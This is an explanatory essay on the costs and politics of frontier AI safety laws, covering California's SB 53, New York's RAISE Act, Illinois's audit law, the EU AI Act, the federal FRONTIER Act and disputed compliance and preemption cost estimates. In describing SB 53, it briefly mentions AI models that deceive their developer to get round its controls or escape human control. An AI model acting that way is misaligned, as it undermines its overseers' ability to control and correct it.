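# The political economy of AI safety regulation: costs, party division and the claim that the risks are overstated

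## What AI safety rules require and why their politics is hard

AI safety rules are legal duties on companies that develop artificial intelligence, meant to prevent serious harm from the most capable systems. They may require a developer to publish a plan for managing the most serious risks, report dangerous incidents to a public authority, open its records to an outside auditor, or refrain from punishing employees who raise an alarm. The European Union adopted a law with such duties in 2024. In the United States, developers had made only voluntary commitments until California passed a law in 2025. New York and Illinois followed, and a federal bill is now before Congress.

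The rules apply to frontier models, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day. Capability is hard to measure, so legislators instead use the amount of computation a developer uses to train a model. During training, software adjusts the model's internal numbers (its "weights") until the model performs well on a large body of data. The American laws set the threshold at 10^26 operations (single arithmetic steps). Outside estimates put Grok 3 and Grok 4, both from Elon Musk's company xAI, above it. Few companies can afford training on this scale. *What is California's AI safety law?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank Brookings, puts the number of companies covered by California's law at about five to eight, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft.

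### California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. New York and Illinois borrowed much of its text. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), described the California bill's approach as "very light-touch".

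The law has two tiers. Any company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations is a "frontier developer". With each new model it must publish a short transparency report giving the release date, the intended uses, any restrictions on use and a way for the public to contact the company. A frontier developer that, with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year is a "large frontier developer" and has heavier duties.

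The main requirement is a "frontier AI framework", a public document in which the company explains how it manages catastrophic risk. It has to cover how the company decides that a model's abilities have become dangerous, what it does then, how it uses outside evaluators, how it protects unreleased weights from theft, and how it controls the use of its models inside the company. The statute defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must come about in one of three ways: the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; it carries out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or it escapes the control of its developer or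 user.

SB 53 does not specify how much risk is too much. A company writes and publishes its own plan, and the state can fine it for failing to follow that plan. This spares officials from setting technical standards for a technology that changes every few months, but a company could publish a vague plan, follow it and stay within the law. Brookings also worries that the reports may become boilerplate. Kumayama, Levi and colleagues point out in *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* that the law creates no new liability for harm caused by an AI system.

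A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and must alert the authorities within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. But most of the listed incidents count only once harm has occurred. For example, the developer must report the theft of a model's weights only if it results in death or bodily injury. The exception is a model that deceives its own developer to get round the developer's controls. The developer must report this even if nobody is hurt, provided it happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

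The whistleblower clauses protect employees whose job is to assess or manage these risks, and large developers must also give them an anonymous internal reporting channel. Legislators removed contractors from the bill, so the clauses do not protect them. Only the state attorney general can seek penalties, which reach $1 million per violation. That is 0.2 per cent of a year's sales for a company just over the revenue line, and a far smaller share for the largest firms.

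### The other laws and bills

SB 53 had a stricter predecessor, SB 1047, which the California legislature passed in 2024 and Newsom vetoed. Senator Scott Wiener wrote both bills. ZwillGen's *California SB 53 and Other Developing AI Legislation* (2025) lists the provisions of SB 1047 that SB 53 lacks: safety procedures before training starts, the ability to shut a model down fully, yearly audits by outsiders, incident reports within 72 hours, and fines set as a percentage of a model's computing cost. SB 1047 would have required developers to take particular precautions, whereas SB 53 requires them to disclose the precautions they have chosen.

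New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was also softened after the legislature passed it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 but objected in a memorandum that it would impose "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). In March 2026 she signed amendments that bring it close to California's law. The maximum fines fell from $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones to $1 million and $3 million. The Act still differs from California's law in giving developers 72 hours to report an incident and in creating an office within the state's Department of Financial Services that, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*, will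 evaluate the large developers. The department also has broad power to write further rules, so the Act may come to require more than its text now does. It takes effect on January 1, 2027.

Illinois added the audit that California had dropped. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, and from January 1, 2028 a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* calls it the first state law to require this. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, the fee may not depend on the findings, and the developer must publish a redacted version of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* also lets the developer insist that auditors read sensitive material on its premises and take no notes away. The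 auditor checks whether the company has complied with the Act's requirements for its framework, but the company still decides whether a model is safe enough to release.

The EU AI Act is a much larger law with a chapter on general-purpose models. All providers of such models must keep technical documentation and publish a summary of their training data. The Act presumes that a model carries "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The provider of such a model must also test it, assess and reduce the risks, secure it against theft and report serious incidents. These duties have applied since August 2025, and since August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to fine providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $50 billion, the maximum fine is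 $1.5 billion, compared with $1 million in California. But as Brookings notes, California requires developers to publish their safety frameworks, while in Europe they submit them privately to regulators.

In Congress, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. Its requirements depend on a developer's revenue and spending, according to Rep. Lori Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). A developer with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would need a published framework and a yearly compliance audit. A laboratory funded mainly by investors, with few sales, could therefore fall under the federal duties while escaping California's heavier ones. Above $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, a developer would also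 have to retain a licensed "independent verification organization" to judge whether its precautions are good enough. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. There is no agreed method for that calculation, and much would depend on the verifier.

The bill also drops the condition in California's SB 53 that someone must be harmed before the theft of model weights or a loss of control counts as an incident. Unlike SB 53, it would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The suspension could last 45 days on a preliminary finding and 90 days, renewable, on a full one.

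The bill's final form is uncertain because Trahan is rewriting it, partly to let stronger state laws stand. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a Politico report that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes. The current Congress ends in early January, and any bill it has not passed by then lapses.

| Law or bill | Who is covered | Main duty | Maximum penalty | Status, December 2026 |
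|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations that cost over $100 million to train | Safety procedures before training, shutdown ability, yearly audit | A percentage of the model's computing cost | Vetoed in 2024 |
| California SB 53 | Developers above 10^26 operations; heavier duties above $500 million revenue | Published safety framework; incident reports within 15 days | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
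| New York RAISE Act | As in California | Published safety framework; incident reports within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million | Signed; takes effect January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | As in California | Published safety framework with yearly independent audit | $1 million, then $3 million | Signed; takes effect January 2027, framework and audits from 2028 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | All providers; heavier duties above 10^25 operations | Testing, risk reduction and incident reports to regulators | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties apply; fines possible since August 2026 |
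| Federal FRONTIER Act | Developers above 10^26 operations; heavier duties by revenue and AI spending | Framework and yearly audit; licensed verifiers for the largest | $1 million per violation per day; $10 million for defying an emergency order | In House committee, under revision |

### Frontier safety rules and broader AI laws

Most AI legislation regulates particular uses of AI. Colorado's AI Act of 2024, for instance, required reasonable care to protect people from discrimination by systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan, a school place or medical care. It applied regardless of how much computation went into the model. A law of that kind can reach any employer, bank or hospital that uses AI, including firms that have never trained a model. Colorado replaced the act in May 2026 with a lighter law based on giving notice, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No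 President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports. Privacy statutes and rules for companion chatbots also apply whatever the size of the model.

The distinction matters most when someone quotes a cost. In November 2025 the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, estimated that a federal law overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) explains that about $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue the group's economist expects from faster adoption of AI, and that the result rests on the group's own assumptions. The estimate covers state AI laws in general. By the same analysis, states enacted 131 of them in 2025 alone, while only three states now have a frontier safety law. Citing the $600 billion against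 SB 53 therefore attributes the estimated cost of all state AI laws to one disclosure law that applies to a handful of developers. Similarly, the EU AI Act regulates hiring and credit systems as well as frontier models, so an estimate for the whole Act doesn't show the cost of one chapter.

### Concentrated costs, diffuse benefits

A frontier safety rule can be hard to pass even if it costs society little, as an invented example shows. Suppose a rule costs each of six AI companies $20 million a year, or $120 million in all, and lowers the yearly chance of an accident doing $100 billion of damage from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent. The expected saving is 0.5 per cent of $100 billion, or $500 million a year, about four times the cost. Divided among 340 million Americans, the saving is roughly $1.50 each.

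Each company has good reason to spend a few million dollars on lobbyists to stop the rule. Hardly anyone will give up an afternoon to defend a benefit worth $1.50, and most people will never hear of the rule. Political scientists call this a policy with concentrated costs and diffuse benefits. A few organised parties lose a lot while many unorganised people gain a little, so legislators hear mainly from those who lose.

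With AI the imbalance is worse than the arithmetic suggests, because the benefit is uncertain as well as thinly spread. A company can show a legislator its legal bills, but supporters of the rule cannot show an accident that it prevented, and experts disagree about numbers like the 1 per cent in the example. Some of the losses from a rule may be thinly spread too. If a rule delays a useful product, each of the product's users loses a little, and they are no better organised than the people the rule protects.

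The recent record fits the pattern only in part. Three states did pass laws, and Anthropic, which SB 53 regulates, supported the bill. But according to the Assembly committee's analysis, legislators dropped SB 53's audits and cut its top fine from $10 million to $1 million to address opponents' concerns. Companies may also want some rules, if only to have one set instead of several.

This reasoning doesn't show that any particular rule is good. The rule in the example deserved to pass because its benefits, in invented numbers, were four times its cost. If the danger had been small enough or the cost high enough, the companies would have been right to fight it. For the real laws, the numbers are disputed. The questions to answer are what the rules cost and who pays, whether they are dividing voters and politicians by party as climate policy did, and whether the danger is great enough to justify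 them.

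## What the rules cost the companies that must follow them

Officials estimate how many hours a typical company will need to comply with a rule, then multiply those hours by an hourly wage and by the number of companies. They add fees for outside auditors or testers. If the rule delays a product's sale, the lost sales also belong in the total, but they are much harder to estimate.

The cost of a safety law to a company includes only the work the company would not have done anyway. If a developer already tests its models to see whether they can help someone build a biological weapon, and would keep doing so without a law, then a law requiring those tests adds only the paperwork around them. Frontier developers had voluntarily promised much of this work before any state legislated, so the total budget of a company's safety team is a poor measure of what SB 53 costs it.

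### A reporting rule for a handful of companies

In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, proposed that frontier developers report to it every quarter. The rule would have covered anyone training a model with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold the states later used, and anyone acquiring a very large computing cluster. Each report would cover the company's plans for the next six months. BIS would then send the company questions, including about the security of the model's weights and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do something dangerous. The company would have 30 days to answer, and seven days to answer any follow-up questions.

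The proposal (Federal Register, 2024) estimated the burden at 5,000 hours a year for all companies together and gave no figure in dollars. BIS thought that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds. If 15 did, each would spend an average of about 333 hours a year. Economists assessing a different rule for California used a rate of $100.61 an hour for lawyers. At that rate, the annual cost would be about $33,500 per company, or $503,000 for all 15.

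Three trade associations told BIS that 333 hours was too low. CCIA (2024) wrote that the figure "vastly underestimates" the work. The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA, 2024) cited its members' experience and worried about start-ups. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *CTEC Comments AI Models Computing Commerce Final* (2024) gives the fullest explanation, drawing on a survey of members. The Chamber wrote that a single report would need the people who run the computing clusters, the people who build the models, evaluators and red-teamers, the business staff who forecast demand, and the lawyers who support them all. It also wrongly called 333 hours a maximum. If the total is fixed at 5,000 hours, each company spends more time when fewer companies qualify, so five companies would spend 1,000 hours each.

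The objection is plausible, since coordinating that many teams four times a year takes time. But none of the three associations gave its own estimate. BIS had already run a compulsory survey on the same subjects in January 2024, so the companies that answered it had some idea how long the work took. All three associations asked for reports once a year, or at most twice, which would have reduced the burden whatever its size.

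Rinehart (2025), in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, an article for the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a free-market think tank, cites an outside estimate of $570,000 to $815,500 a year per company. The estimate came from Peko Wan, the chief executive of Pundi X, which helps shops accept cryptocurrency and is not a frontier developer. Her upper figure is 24 times the $33,500 above, but it would still be less than 0.2 per cent of sales for a company with $500 million in revenue.

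The disagreement was never resolved. Taft's *Federal AI De-Regulation Begins With Day One of Trump Administration* records that President Trump revoked the executive order behind the rule on January 20, 2025. According to the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), the Biden administration had never issued a final version of the rule, and the new administration froze unfinished rules.

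The same method gives a rough estimate for California's SB 53, which requires more than the BIS rule did. If each large developer needed ten extra full-time staff to comply, they would work about 20,000 hours a year. At the lawyer's rate, that would cost $2 million per company, or $16 million for eight companies. A company with revenue just over $500 million, the threshold for the law's heavier tier, would pay 0.4 per cent of its sales. The staffing level is a guess, but even if it were ten times too low, that company would pay 4 per cent. Illinois's yearly audit would add a fee.

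### A rule for tens of thousands of companies

California's privacy regulator has written rules that affect far more businesses. One requires a business to assess the risks before it sells personal information, processes sensitive information or uses automated systems for significant decisions about people. Another requires a business to tell people before it uses such systems in areas like lending, housing, education or hiring, and to let them opt out. Rinehart sets out the official cost assessment, which economists from a Berkeley consultancy and California State University prepared while the rules were still in draft.

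For the risk assessments, the economists assumed each business would need 120 hours of work in the first year. They averaged the hourly wages of office staff ($25.91), compliance officers ($42.67) and lawyers ($100.61) to get $56.40, or $6,768 per business. They did not know how many of the 52,326 businesses under California's privacy law would have to do an assessment, so they calculated totals for a quarter, half and all of them, which came to $89 million, $177 million and $354 million. The published figure of $207 million is the average of the three. For automated decisions, they assumed 240 to 360 hours of a programmer's time at $91.14 an hour, which gave a total of $835 million.

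| Rule | Hours per company, first year | Cost per company | Number of companies | Total, first year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIS reporting rule | 333 | About $33,500 | 15 | About $0.5 million |
| California, risk assessments | 120 | $6,768 | 13,082 to 52,326 | $207 million |
| California, automated decisions | 240 to 360 | $21,874 to $32,810 | 13,082 to 52,326 | $835 million |

A company under the BIS rule would have paid about as much as one under California's rule on automated decisions. The California totals are 400 to 1,700 times larger almost entirely because the rules apply to far more businesses. A frontier safety law would have to cost each developer tens of millions of dollars a year to match those totals.

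When industry groups add up the cost of AI regulation, it is easy to overlook which rules impose it. Crenshaw and Richards (2025), writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, put the cost of California's "10-page rule on algorithms" at over half a billion dollars. Businesses pay that cost because they use software to decide whom to hire or lend to, so repealing SB 53 would not save them any money.

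### Checking the critique

Rinehart thinks the official figures are too low. To show how large the burden could be, he converts them into ten-year costs of $4 billion to $7 billion for the risk-assessment rule and $18 billion to $28 billion for the rule on automated decisions. Neither range is consistent with the annual figures he quotes.

The risk-assessment rule costs $207 million in the first year and $31 million to $62 million in each later year, for a total of $486 million to $765 million over ten years. The rule on automated decisions costs $835 million in the first year and $125 million to $250 million in each later year, for a ten-year total of $2.0 billion to $3.1 billion. Rinehart discounts future costs by 2 per cent a year, because a dollar spent later is worth less than a dollar spent now. Applying the same discount lowers the totals to roughly $0.5–0.7 billion and $1.8–2.8 billion.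 These are almost exactly a tenth of Rinehart's totals, which suggests a misplaced decimal point.

His other scenarios appear to contain the same error. In his preferred scenario, all 52,326 businesses must comply, at a cost of $8–12 billion for risk assessments and $31–49 billion for automated decisions. With the error corrected, the two rules together would cost about $4–6 billion over ten years, or roughly $8,000 to $11,000 a year for each business. His highest estimate, $210 billion for automated decisions if every business hires contractors at market rates, should be about $21 billion.

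Rinehart's criticisms of the method don't depend on these totals, and some are good. Averaging three scenarios hides the cost of the one in which the rule applies to everybody. The assessment also assumes that businesses use their own staff, but many small firms would have to hire a consultant. At the $148 an hour that Rinehart found for cybersecurity consultants, the 120 hours would cost $17,760 instead of $6,768. Official estimates of hours also often rest on one analyst's judgement. Rinehart cites a 2018 review of 200 such estimates by the Government Accountability Office, the auditor that works for Congress. One was too low by as much as $270 million, and another was too high by more than 12 million hours. Errors in both directions are a reason to distrust the estimates, but not to assume that they are all too low.

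To get better numbers, Rinehart asked three AI chatbots to play the part of a compliance officer and estimate the hours.

| Rule, first year | Official hours | ChatGPT | Claude and Grok |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, risk assessments | 120 | 90 to 250 | 400 to 580 |
| California, automated decisions | 240 to 360 | 80 to 300 | 450 to 730 |
| BIS reporting rule | 333 | 280 | 1,140 (Claude), 380 (Grok) |

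He concludes that the models "consistently predicted much higher compliance costs" than the officials did. This is right for California's later years but not for the first year. Even ChatGPT's estimate for risk assessments in the later years was 40 to 150 hours a year, compared with 18 to 36 in the official estimate. For the first year, ChatGPT's estimates were below the official figure on the BIS rule and mostly below it on automated decisions, while Grok's was only 14 per cent above it on the BIS rule.

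More seriously, nobody compared the chatbots' answers with what any company spent. Rinehart took the idea from a 2024 study by Park and colleagues, who built simulations of 1,052 people from long interviews and measured how well each simulation reproduced the real person's attitudes and behaviour. Rinehart's chatbots had no interviews to work from, and he had no real compliance officer to check them against. The three models were trained on much the same public writing and may make the same mistakes, so agreement among them is weak evidence. Rinehart calls the estimates "heroic" and offers them as a gut check, and they shouldn't carry more weight than that. A survey of the hours spent on compliance at companies already following the California rules would be far more useful.

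### Delay and the race with China

Delay probably costs a frontier developer more than paperwork does. If a company expects to earn $2 billion from a new model in its first year, or about $5.5 million a day, a rule that holds up the release by a week defers $38 million of sales. That is more than a thousand times the $33,500 in the BIS example. The company would still make some of those sales later, but a rival may take the rest.

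Opponents of safety rules often argue that the rules would slow American companies and not Chinese ones. If so, the cost could be much larger than any company's legal bill. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the argument to technology executives such as Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, who told President Trump in a full-page newspaper advertisement that America must win "the AI War". The investor Marc Andreessen cited the threat of Chinese dominance in an essay against safety regulation.

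In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2025) estimates how much safety rules would cost AI companies. He starts from the budgets of METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that test AI models for dangerous abilities, which he puts at about $5 million and $15 million a year. He allows $25 million for a company to do similar work itself. He expected OpenAI's GPT-6 to cost $25 billion to $75 billion to train, so testing would add at most 0.1 per cent to that cost. People at AI companies told him that most of the real cost would come from complexity, staff and delay, and suggested a figure ten times higher, or 1 per cent. He adds perhaps another 1 per cent for rules that safety advocates might ask for next, such as outside audits and chips that report their location.

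Alexander estimated that the United States had ten times as much computing power as China, which he equated with a lead of one to two years. If rules make training 2 per cent more expensive, an American company can train a model about 9.8 times larger than China's best instead of 10 times. Assuming each tenfold increase in computing power adds the same amount of time to the lead, this shortens the American lead by three to six days.

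The result depends heavily on the price of the training run. If a run costs $1 billion, $25 million of testing adds 2.5 per cent, and the same tenfold allowance for staff and delay would bring the total to 25 per cent. A smaller developer would presumably buy less testing, since none of the state laws specifies an amount. But Alexander's 1 per cent applies to the richest companies and should not be assumed for every company above the 10^26 threshold.

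Rohit Krishnan, who writes about technology and economics, accepts most of Alexander's premises but rejects his conclusion. In *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* (2025), he argues that a company can't add safety compliance as a separate department without changing how the rest of the company works, because engineers have to wait for approvals, attend meetings and write documents, and the whole organisation tries out new ideas more slowly. At Facebook, by his count, about 2,000 of 80,000 employees (2.5 per cent) work in the legal department, but he believes they slow the business by far more than that share. He also suspects that compliance work would put off the young researchers whom AI companies most want to hire.

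Alexander's figure already includes some of this friction, because he multiplied the direct cost by ten to cover complexity, staff and delay. They disagree about whether friction raises companies' costs or slows all their work. A 2 per cent rise in costs would shorten the American lead by a few days. But if compliance made American companies 5 per cent slower at everything while Chinese companies carried on as before, the Americans would lose about 18 days of their lead every year, and a six-month lead would be gone in ten years. With a 20 per cent slowdown, it would be gone in two and a half years.

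Neither writer has measured the slowdown. Alexander relies on what a few people at AI companies told him, and Krishnan gives no evidence of how much Facebook's lawyers slow it down. Krishnan also grants that the lawyers may be worth it because they prevent trouble, and that most of the rules now proposed don't yet seem to do the harm he fears. He worries partly that the rules will keep growing, as financial regulation did after 2008 and aviation security did after 2001.

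The American lead over China has turned out to be shorter than Alexander assumed. This helps Krishnan's side, because a delay of a few weeks matters more with a lead of six to eight months than with a lead of two years. The National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reports that US government tests in May 2026 found the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the best American models. Tests in July rated another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, as comparable to an American model released about six months earlier, according to the same article.

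But this objection applies only to rules that cause delay, and the rules differ greatly in how much they cause. *Cruxes on US lead for some domestic AI regulation*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, separates limits on large training runs, which would slow American developers, from incident reporting and clearer liability, which would not necessarily slow them. SB 53 belongs in the second group because it does not require developers to get permission before releasing a model. The outside verifiers in the federal FRONTIER Act could cause more delay because they would judge whether a company's precautions are good enough.

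Federal action can cause delay even without a safety statute. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order asking developers to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity* reports that an earlier version allowed 90 days, and adds that companies may find the voluntary scheme hard to refuse. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) cites an unnamed source who credits the shorter window to David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser. Thirty days is between an eighth and a sixth of the American lead measured by the government's testers. The true loss would be smaller, because a company can run its own final tests and keep training its next model while officials examine the current one.

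In the other, more abrupt case, the Commerce Department used export controls on June 12, 2026, to make Anthropic suspend access to its new models Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to the National Law Review. Fable came back on July 1 with extra safeguards, but Mythos stayed restricted to approved American institutions. During those weeks, the company could not sell its best models to most of the world, a cost that a count of compliance hours would almost entirely leave out.

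Alexander also argues that export policy on chips affects the race far more than safety rules do, a point that holds even with the shorter lead. He cites projections from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that the United States would add 31 times as much computing power as China in 2026 if nobody smuggled chips, and 10 times as much if smuggling continued at its usual rate. Openly selling advanced chips to China would cut the ratio to about two. He also argues that safety rules could help the American side, because SB 53 requires developers to explain how they protect their model weights from theft. Krishnan replies that companies already guard weights worth billions of dollars, and that Chinese progress does not seem to depend on stealing them.

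### Why small firms pay more, and what thresholds do about it

Much of the work of compliance is the same whatever the size of the company. Somebody has to read the law, write the safety framework and set up a way to report incidents. If this costs $2 million a year, it is 0.002 per cent of revenue for a company that takes in $100 billion and 20 per cent for one that takes in $10 million. The small company is also less likely to employ a lawyer who knows the subject, so it pays a consultant's rates, as Rinehart points out.

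This is a serious difficulty for rules on the use of AI. Crenshaw and Richards calculate that California's new privacy, cybersecurity and algorithm rules will cost a small business nearly $16,000 a year. Their example is a local coffee shop owner who thinks twice about using AI to expand into other states, but California's privacy law applies only to businesses with large revenues or a great deal of personal data, which few coffee shops have. A medium-sized lender or recruitment agency is a better example. Alexander, who favours frontier safety rules, agrees with the Chamber here. He thinks laws like Colorado's original AI Act do more damage than safety rules because they burden small businesses and nonprofits that have no legal department, some of which will decide not to use AI at all.

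Frontier safety laws spare small firms the cost of compliance by setting computing and revenue thresholds. BIS reasoned similarly in 2024 when it certified that its rule would not significantly affect small entities, because only "well-resourced technology companies" could afford so much computing power.

A company with $499 million in revenue that wins one more contract becomes subject to all the requirements of the heavier tier at once, so it has some reason to delay growth or arrange its sales to stay below the threshold. At $2 million a year, that reason is weak for a company of this size. A threshold based on computing power will also cover smaller companies over time, because chips are getting cheaper and more companies will be able to afford 10^26 operations. BIS expected the number of companies under its rule to rise for this reason, and planned to revise the threshold as the technology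 changed. If legislators leave the threshold unchanged, start-ups will eventually cross it, and SIIA's worry about them will become more realistic than it was in 2024.

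## What the rules could cost the wider economy, and when that is worth paying

A rule can also harm people who never have to comply with it. If a software company spends a year on legal questions before selling a diagnostic program to hospitals, some patients will get their diagnosis too late, and that loss won't appear in any accounts. Economists call such lost output or benefits an opportunity cost. For a technology that may spread through the whole economy, it could be far larger than a few developers' compliance costs. It is also harder to estimate, because economists have to compare the real world with one without the rule.

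### The $600 billion estimate

The best-known American figure is the $600 billion that CCIA expects the federal government to gain by 2035 if Congress overrides, or preempts, state AI laws. CCIA lobbies for companies including Amazon, Apple, Meta and Google, according to CFO Dive. *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025), by CCIA's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, attributes $561 billion of the total to extra tax revenue and $39 billion to savings on contractors.

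The tax figure starts from a forecast by the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania. Arnon (2025) estimated in *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* that 40 per cent of labour income goes to work that generative AI could do. He assumed that automating 23 per cent of that work would eventually be profitable, and that it would cut labour costs by 25 per cent at first and 40 per cent later. He spread the gain over time according to how quickly businesses adopted earlier technologies, such as the web and cloud computing. On these assumptions, AI makes the American economy 1.5 per cent larger in 2035 than it would be without AI.

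Wagener applied the 1.5 per cent to the GDP projected for 2035, $43.9 trillion, and got $659 billion. He assumed the gain would grow in equal steps from 2026, which gives $3.2 trillion of extra output over the ten years. The federal government usually collects 17.3 per cent of GDP, so it would collect $561 billion of that extra output.

But Arnon's 1.5 per cent is the whole effect of AI, and Wagener attributes all of it to preemption. He is therefore assuming that AI will add nothing to the economy for ten years unless Congress overrides the states. That can't be right, because more than a quarter of American workers already used generative AI at work in late 2024, according to a survey that Arnon cites.

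Wagener's procurement figure rests on a different assumption. He starts with CCIA's own finding that workers who use AI are 15 per cent more productive on average, supposes that preemption would raise adoption among federal contractors by 20 per cent, and multiplies the two to get 3 per cent. He then takes 3 per cent of the $1.3 trillion the government would spend on professional services over a decade. He offers no evidence for the 20 per cent, but it is at least an estimate of what preemption would change. If preemption raised adoption across the economy by 20 per cent, it would account for a sixth of AI's effect, and the extra tax revenue would be about $94 billion. If state laws instead removed a tenth of the effect, the extra revenue from preemption would be about $56 billion.

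The total also depends on how much AI will add to the economy, and Arnon's forecast is the lowest of the four that Wagener lists. Goldman Sachs expects $4.5 trillion of extra output a year by 2035. The table gives the revenue at stake under both forecasts, using Wagener's method for everything else.

| Share of AI's effect that state laws would remove | Extra revenue, 2026–2035, on Penn Wharton's forecast | On Goldman Sachs's forecast |
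|---|---|---|
| All of it (CCIA's assumption) | $561 billion | $3.8 trillion |
| One sixth | $94 billion | $640 billion |
| One tenth | $56 billion | $380 billion |
| One hundredth | $6 billion | $38 billion |

A supporter of preemption could therefore defend a figure near $600 billion by arguing that AI's effect will be as large as Goldman Sachs expects and that state laws would reduce it by about 15 per cent. That argument would be worth debating, but it needs evidence of how state laws affect AI adoption, which CCIA does not provide.

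In what Arnon calls "very preliminary analysis", his group estimates that AI as a whole would reduce federal deficits by $400 billion between 2026 and 2035, which is less than CCIA expects from preemption alone. Part of the gap probably comes from timing, because Arnon expects very little growth from AI in the first years. Wagener assumes equal steps, which by 2027 add about twice as much output as Arnon's growth rates imply. AI may also change what the government spends, so extra tax revenue isn't the same as a saving. *Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US*, a Brookings working paper, lists longer lives and higher defence spending among the ways AI could affect the budget.

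Six months earlier, CCIA's *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (2025) had put the benefit much lower, at up to $269 billion, made up of $65 billion in procurement and $204 billion in tax. Here too Wagener credited AI's whole effect to preemption, using a forecast that AI would add 0.4 percentage points to growth each year. He counted the gain as $120 billion in every year of the decade. But if the economy grows 0.4 points faster every year, the gain is $120 billion in the first year, $240 billion in the second and so on, and the tax on the total comes to about $1.1 trillion. The May estimate therefore understated the gain implied by its own growth forecast, while overstating how much of that gain was due to preemption. The tax figure nearly tripled between May and November without any new evidence about state laws.

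If AI greatly raises productivity, slowing it down would be expensive. Axios' *What an AI productivity surge would mean for the fiscal outlook* (2026) describes a scenario in which productivity grows by 2.5 per cent a year for five years, compared with 1.8 per cent over the past decade, while the economy stays at full employment. In that scenario, the federal deficit in 2035 is 3.7 per cent of GDP instead of 6.2 per cent. On the GDP projection that CCIA uses, the difference is about $1.1 trillion in that year.

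### The argument about fragmented markets

The reasoning behind CCIA's figure is more convincing than the figure itself. A company that sells AI tools in every state may have to build different features for each one, rewrite its contracts and keep track of new laws every year. State legislators introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025. Wagener expects each state to pass two or three AI laws a year, and argues that the country would gradually split into fifty small markets. Developers would then have less reason to invest, and employers would have less choice. A single state's law can also affect the whole country, because if a large state lets individuals sue over a category of AI tool, insurers may refuse to cover it anywhere.

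Rinehart makes a similar argument in his testimony to Congress's Joint Economic Committee. He sees the main danger as a costly patchwork of badly designed state laws, and recommends narrow federal preemption along with pilot programmes for new AI products. Frazier warned a House Judiciary subcommittee that "parochial, unneighborly state laws" could deprive Americans of the full benefits of AI.

Fragmentation costs more when state laws conflict than when they merely differ. A company can give a notice everywhere even if only one state requires it, but if one state requires what another forbids, the company has to build two products or leave one of the states. Wagener says that state requirements are beginning to diverge, but he doesn't name two laws that a company cannot obey together. The problem is small so far for frontier safety rules because New York and Illinois copied much of California's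 text. A developer that reports incidents within New York's 72-hour deadline and hires the auditor that Illinois requires has met most of the three states' requirements.

CCIA also leaves out any benefits of the state laws. In S&P Global's (2025) report on the preemption debate, Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, pointed to children's online safety, help for workers facing automation, and privacy. A full account would subtract the value of such protections from the savings, while allowing for any federal protections that replaced them.

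### What happened after Europe's data protection law

Economists can measure a rule's opportunity cost only after the rule has been in force for some time. The state safety laws are too new, and nobody appears to have measured how any AI safety law has affected investment or output. The closest available evidence comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the privacy law that the EU adopted in 2016 and began to enforce in May 2018. Violators face fines of up to 4 per cent of their worldwide revenue.

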